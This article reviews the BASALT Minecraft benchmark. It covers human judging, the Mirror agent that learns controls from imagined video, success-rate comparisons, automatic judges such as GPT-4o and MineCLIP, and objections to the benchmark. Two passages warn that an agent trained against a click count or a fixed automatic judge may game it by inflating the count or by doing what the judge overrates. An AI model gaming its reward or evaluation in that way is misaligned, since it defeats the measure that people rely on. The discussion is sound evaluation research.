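Many judges of the house task probably skipped through the videos. Judges took 6.3 minutes per pair, including the questions and the written explanation, while a single human attempt lasts 6.5 minutes on average and an agent that never presses Escape runs for 12 minutes. Skipping through may be enough to spot a finished house but not to notice damage to the village along the way.

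For everyday testing, Milani and colleagues suggest simple counts, such as how often an agent clicks the right mouse button, which places blocks. People click it about 180 times while building a house and 20 to 40 times for a waterfall or a pen, while an agent that never clicks it has built nothing. The researchers warn against training an agent to raise such a count, because it could learn to click 180 times without building a house.

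### What the judges' answers showed

No agent beat the human players on any of the criteria. The answers also reveal weaknesses that a single rating hides. The agent from GoUp, the winning team of 2022, came fairly close to the human players in how often it made a waterfall, but it was much worse at choosing a place and taking a picture. This fits its design, since a script can guarantee that the agent empties the bucket, but the team had no script for judging which places and views look good.

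On FindCave, GoUp's agent was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places likely to have caves, but it often failed to find the caves. Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was the cause, in which case improving the detector would help the team more than improving navigation.

Some of the criteria need careful interpretation. The random agent should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, because it achieves nothing and so rarely destroys a house. Milani and colleagues recommend using the random agent to check whether judges' answers make sense.

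They also ran a program that classified the tone of the judges' written explanations. It rated 92% of them as positive when the comparison involved one of the human players, but only 65% for the cloning baseline and 63% for the random agent. The judges' ratings put those two agents more than a point apart, so classifying the tone of comments can't replace asking judges which player did better.

### Mirror: learning the controls from an imagined video

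Mirror uses two networks. The first, a video model, predicts from the game so far what a skilled player's screen would show over the next 1.6 seconds. The second infers which keys and mouse movements would produce those images. The agent carries out those actions, and the video model then predicts again from wherever the agent has ended up.

Ryu and colleagues started from NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano, a general video model, and trained it on about 2,900 hours of play by OpenAI's contractors. They then trained a version for each BASALT task on the human recordings. The training used the video frames but not the recorded actions, apart from mouse positions, which the researchers used to draw a missing cursor.

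The second network begins without knowing what any key does. While the agent plays, the network chooses an action from the frames so far and the imagined next frame:

$$a_t \sim p_\theta(a \mid o_{\le t},\ \hat{o}_{t+1})$$

Afterwards it trains on the frame that really followed, by maximising

$$\log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\ o_{t+1})$$

The real frame o replaces the imagined frame ô, so every attempt gives a correct training example, even a failed one. Suppose the video model's imagined frame shows water flowing from the bucket, but the network hasn't yet learned to pour and turns the camera left. The network didn't follow the plan, but it now has an example of what turning left looks like.

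The video model keeps generating frames that show the water, and the agent adds random variation to its actions. Eventually this variation produces a right click, the water appears, and the network has its first example of pouring. The variation changes slowly, so the agent tends to hold a key down for several frames, as people do. Without the variation, the network could repeat one action forever, because it learns only from its own behaviour.

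Mirror practised for five hours, or 360,000 frames, whereas OpenAI had trained VPT's equivalent of the second network on 1,962 hours of recorded key presses. The five hours don't include training the video model, which took about 4,700 hours of computing on H200 graphics cards for the contractors' recordings alone. The 2022 entrants could use far less computing, although they received VPT already trained.

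### How often the agents succeeded

Ryu and colleagues compared Mirror with the recorded 2022 agents in the 11 test worlds, so each success raises the success rate by about nine percentage points. "Mirror with labels" uses a second network trained on people's recorded actions instead of on its own play.

| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
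| Mirror with labels | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT fine-tuned by cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Mirror gained only one more success on each of the first two tasks from the people's recorded actions, so learning the controls was evidently not its main problem. Ryu and colleagues expect better video models to improve its results further.

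Mirror's lead over UniTeam on FindCave is two worlds, which could easily be luck. The waterfall result is more convincing. If the two were equally good at the task, the chance that Mirror would have all four of their successes is about 4.5%. Mirror's true success rate is still very uncertain, since four out of 11 is compatible with anything from about 11% to 69%.

According to Ryu and colleagues, the cloned agent, KAIROS and UniTeam drifted into situations unlike those in the recordings. GoUp's script could pour the water but froze once the agent was under it, whereas Mirror swam out. Four newer Minecraft agents that follow instructions found caves in 36% to 45% of worlds and never made a waterfall.

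Ryu and colleagues say that Mirror is, to their knowledge, the first method to succeed at MakeWaterfall through learned behaviour alone. They may have overlooked obsidian's 2021 agent, which had learned to pour water, stay nearby and end the episode. Nobody has scored that agent by the same criteria.

All the learning agents failed both the pen task and the house task. The pen task takes people only two minutes, so its length can't fully explain the failures there. It combines building with herding, and one gap in the fence can let the animals out.

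Mirror is strong evidence that an agent can learn a BASALT task from watching people. But it used no comparisons or corrections, so it adds nothing to the weak evidence from KAIROS and others about whether those kinds of feedback help.

### Success rates in place of judges

Ryu and colleagues scored the attempts by fixed criteria instead of asking people to compare them. On FindCave, the agent succeeds if it enters a cave or a ravine. On MakeWaterfall, it must empty its bucket and have the waterfall in view in the last frame. The paper doesn't specify the criteria for the pen and house tasks.

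A success rate is easy to measure and understand. In 2022, UniTeam had the fifth-best rating of eleven teams on MakeWaterfall, yet by these criteria its agent never completed the task. A rating can't show this, because judges who watch two failures can still prefer one of them. A success rate also means the same thing whichever agents are competing.

But the criteria omit much of what made these tasks hard to specify. The instructions call for a beautiful waterfall and a scenic picture, but the score doesn't depend on whether the waterfall is beautiful or the picture scenic. Mirror and GoUp tie at 36%, although GoUp's judges had found its locations and pictures poor. Ryu and colleagues say Mirror's waterfalls are similar to those people make, which may be true, but no independent judge has compared them with GoUp's.

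The house-building task shows the problem more clearly. GoUp succeeds in 91% of worlds and people in 100%, so the task looks nearly solved by success rate. But the 2022 judges, who also considered whether the house suited the village, rated both human players more than a point above GoUp.

The criteria are also easier than the contest's in one respect, because a FindCave agent no longer has to recognise the cave and stop there. Ryu and colleagues kept the ending for MakeWaterfall. Pressing the Escape key doesn't show up in a video, so they trained the video model to generate a grey screen at the point where people had pressed it. They counted that screen as Mirror's picture. If time ran out, they counted the last frame instead.

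GoUp probably scores only 36% because the task requires the agent to end with a good view of the waterfall. The judges saw it make waterfalls at a rate closer to people's, but an agent that pours the water and then stops moving underneath has not taken a picture of the waterfall.

BEDD's rules require people to make the final judgement, so Mirror isn't yet on its leaderboard. Having people judge it on the two tasks it can do would cost about $900. BEDD's questionnaire would give both kinds of result, since judges answer whether the player made a waterfall as well as whose was better.

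### Can a program do the judging?

Milani and colleagues proposed automatic judges as a quick check during development, with people still deciding the final result. Members of UniTeam had already tried this on FindCave. Malato and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise caves, and it was right on 97.89% of test frames. At that rate, it would make about 76 mistakes in a three-minute episode, which has 3,600 frames.

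Malato and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only after 100 frames in a row were identified as showing a cave. This rule can still pass a failed attempt, because mistakes tend to cluster. A dark area can look like a cave for several seconds, and an agent can dig its own hole, which the task forbids. The researchers still had to check such cases by eye.

A general judge would save researchers from building one for each task. Malato and colleagues scored attempts to find an ocean with MineCLIP, a network that measures how well a video of Minecraft matches a written description. Their search agent scored 20.47 and an agent trained by GAIL scored 20.30, a difference much smaller than the variation between attempts. The GAIL agent had never found a cave and had failed every task with a definite goal. Either finding an ocean is unusually easy or, more likely, MineCLIP can't distinguish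 the two agents.

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, do better. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4o to judge videos of Minecraft play. The model writes criteria for the task under six headings, including progress, efficiency and creativity. It then looks at every 30th frame, cites evidence for each criterion and gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

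To test this judge, 20 experienced players compared pairs of videos. The table shows how well each program predicted the players' choices, as an F1 score. The maximum is 100, and coin tosses would score about 50 if both videos were equally likely to win.

| Judge | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
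| GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o averaged 91.5 when Zheng and colleagues instead compared the answers under each of the six headings. They used only the 236 pairs in which the players had chosen a winner, leaving out ties and pairs in which both attempts were bad. BASALT judges often called a draw, so an automatic judge would face many harder cases there.

Zheng and colleagues also asked people to rate single videos. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings for progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two people who rated the same video agreed only slightly better with each other, at 0.83 for progress and 0.69 for creativity. Much of the difficulty in rating creativity therefore comes from disagreement between people, which a better program can't remove.

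The automatic judge cost about an eighth as much as people and was almost five times as fast. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably do better. Zheng and colleagues criticise BEDD because its reliance on human ratings limits how many agents and tasks researchers can test. Their own benchmark has 3,452 basic tasks, too many to judge by hand.

One of those tasks is making a waterfall. GPT-4o scored a version of VPT trained to find diamonds at 0.25 for progress and the instruction-following agent GROOT at 0.15. These scores include partial credit, so they are hard to compare with Ryu and colleagues' rates, where GROOT got 0%. Oddly, the agent trained only to find diamonds did best, which suggests that differences at this level mean little.

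BEDD would be a good test of such a judge because it already contains the videos and people's answers, including the draws. There appears to be no published attempt to use a vision-language model to predict the answers in its 3,049 comparisons. Even a judge that passed this test would be risky to use as a reward, because an agent trained against a fixed judge may learn behaviour that the judge overrates, as in the Atari experiments.

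### Objections to the benchmark

The most damaging objection to BASALT is that a high score does not prove an agent learned anything from people. Agents that used hand-written rules won both contests, and GoUp's agent is still the only one in the table to complete a pen or a house. Milani and colleagues reply that bans on methods take a lot of work to enforce, as the Diamond series had shown, and that they relied on research prizes instead.

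That reply works for a contest but not for a benchmark, which has no prizes. Researchers can instead report scripts separately, as Ryu and colleagues did by marking GoUp's results as pre-programmed. Scripts are then a useful comparison, because a learning method that can't match one has little practical value on that task.

An agent's rating also depends on the opponents it is compared with. BEDD largely fixes this by keeping the same 17 opponents, including two people and a random agent, so a later agent has stable points of comparison. However, adding an agent changes the average and spread that the organisers used to rescale the scores. New judges may also have different standards, and BEDD has no information about who the 2022 judges were, so nobody can check whether people of different backgrounds prefer different houses.

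Milani and colleagues themselves warn that researchers may fit their methods too closely to these four tasks. They recommend developing more tasks without a programmed reward, in Minecraft and elsewhere. The test worlds are also public, so a team could tune its agent to the hill where each waterfall attempt begins.

The benchmark's biggest practical problem is that few people have used it. No BASALT contest after 2022 could be found, and the newest topic listed on AIcrowd's forum for that year's contest dates from November 2022. Much of the later work on these tasks came from former entrants, such as the members of UniTeam, though Mirror is an exception. The cost of judging is one likely reason for the low use, and many researchers interested in human feedback had moved on to language models, which are easier to test.

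Newer Minecraft benchmarks also often use tasks that a program can check. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) has 80 of them, with conditions such as having at least one oak log or four planks. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) describes plans to add harder tasks, including building projects that span several sessions, while keeping its automatic checks "simple and reproducible".
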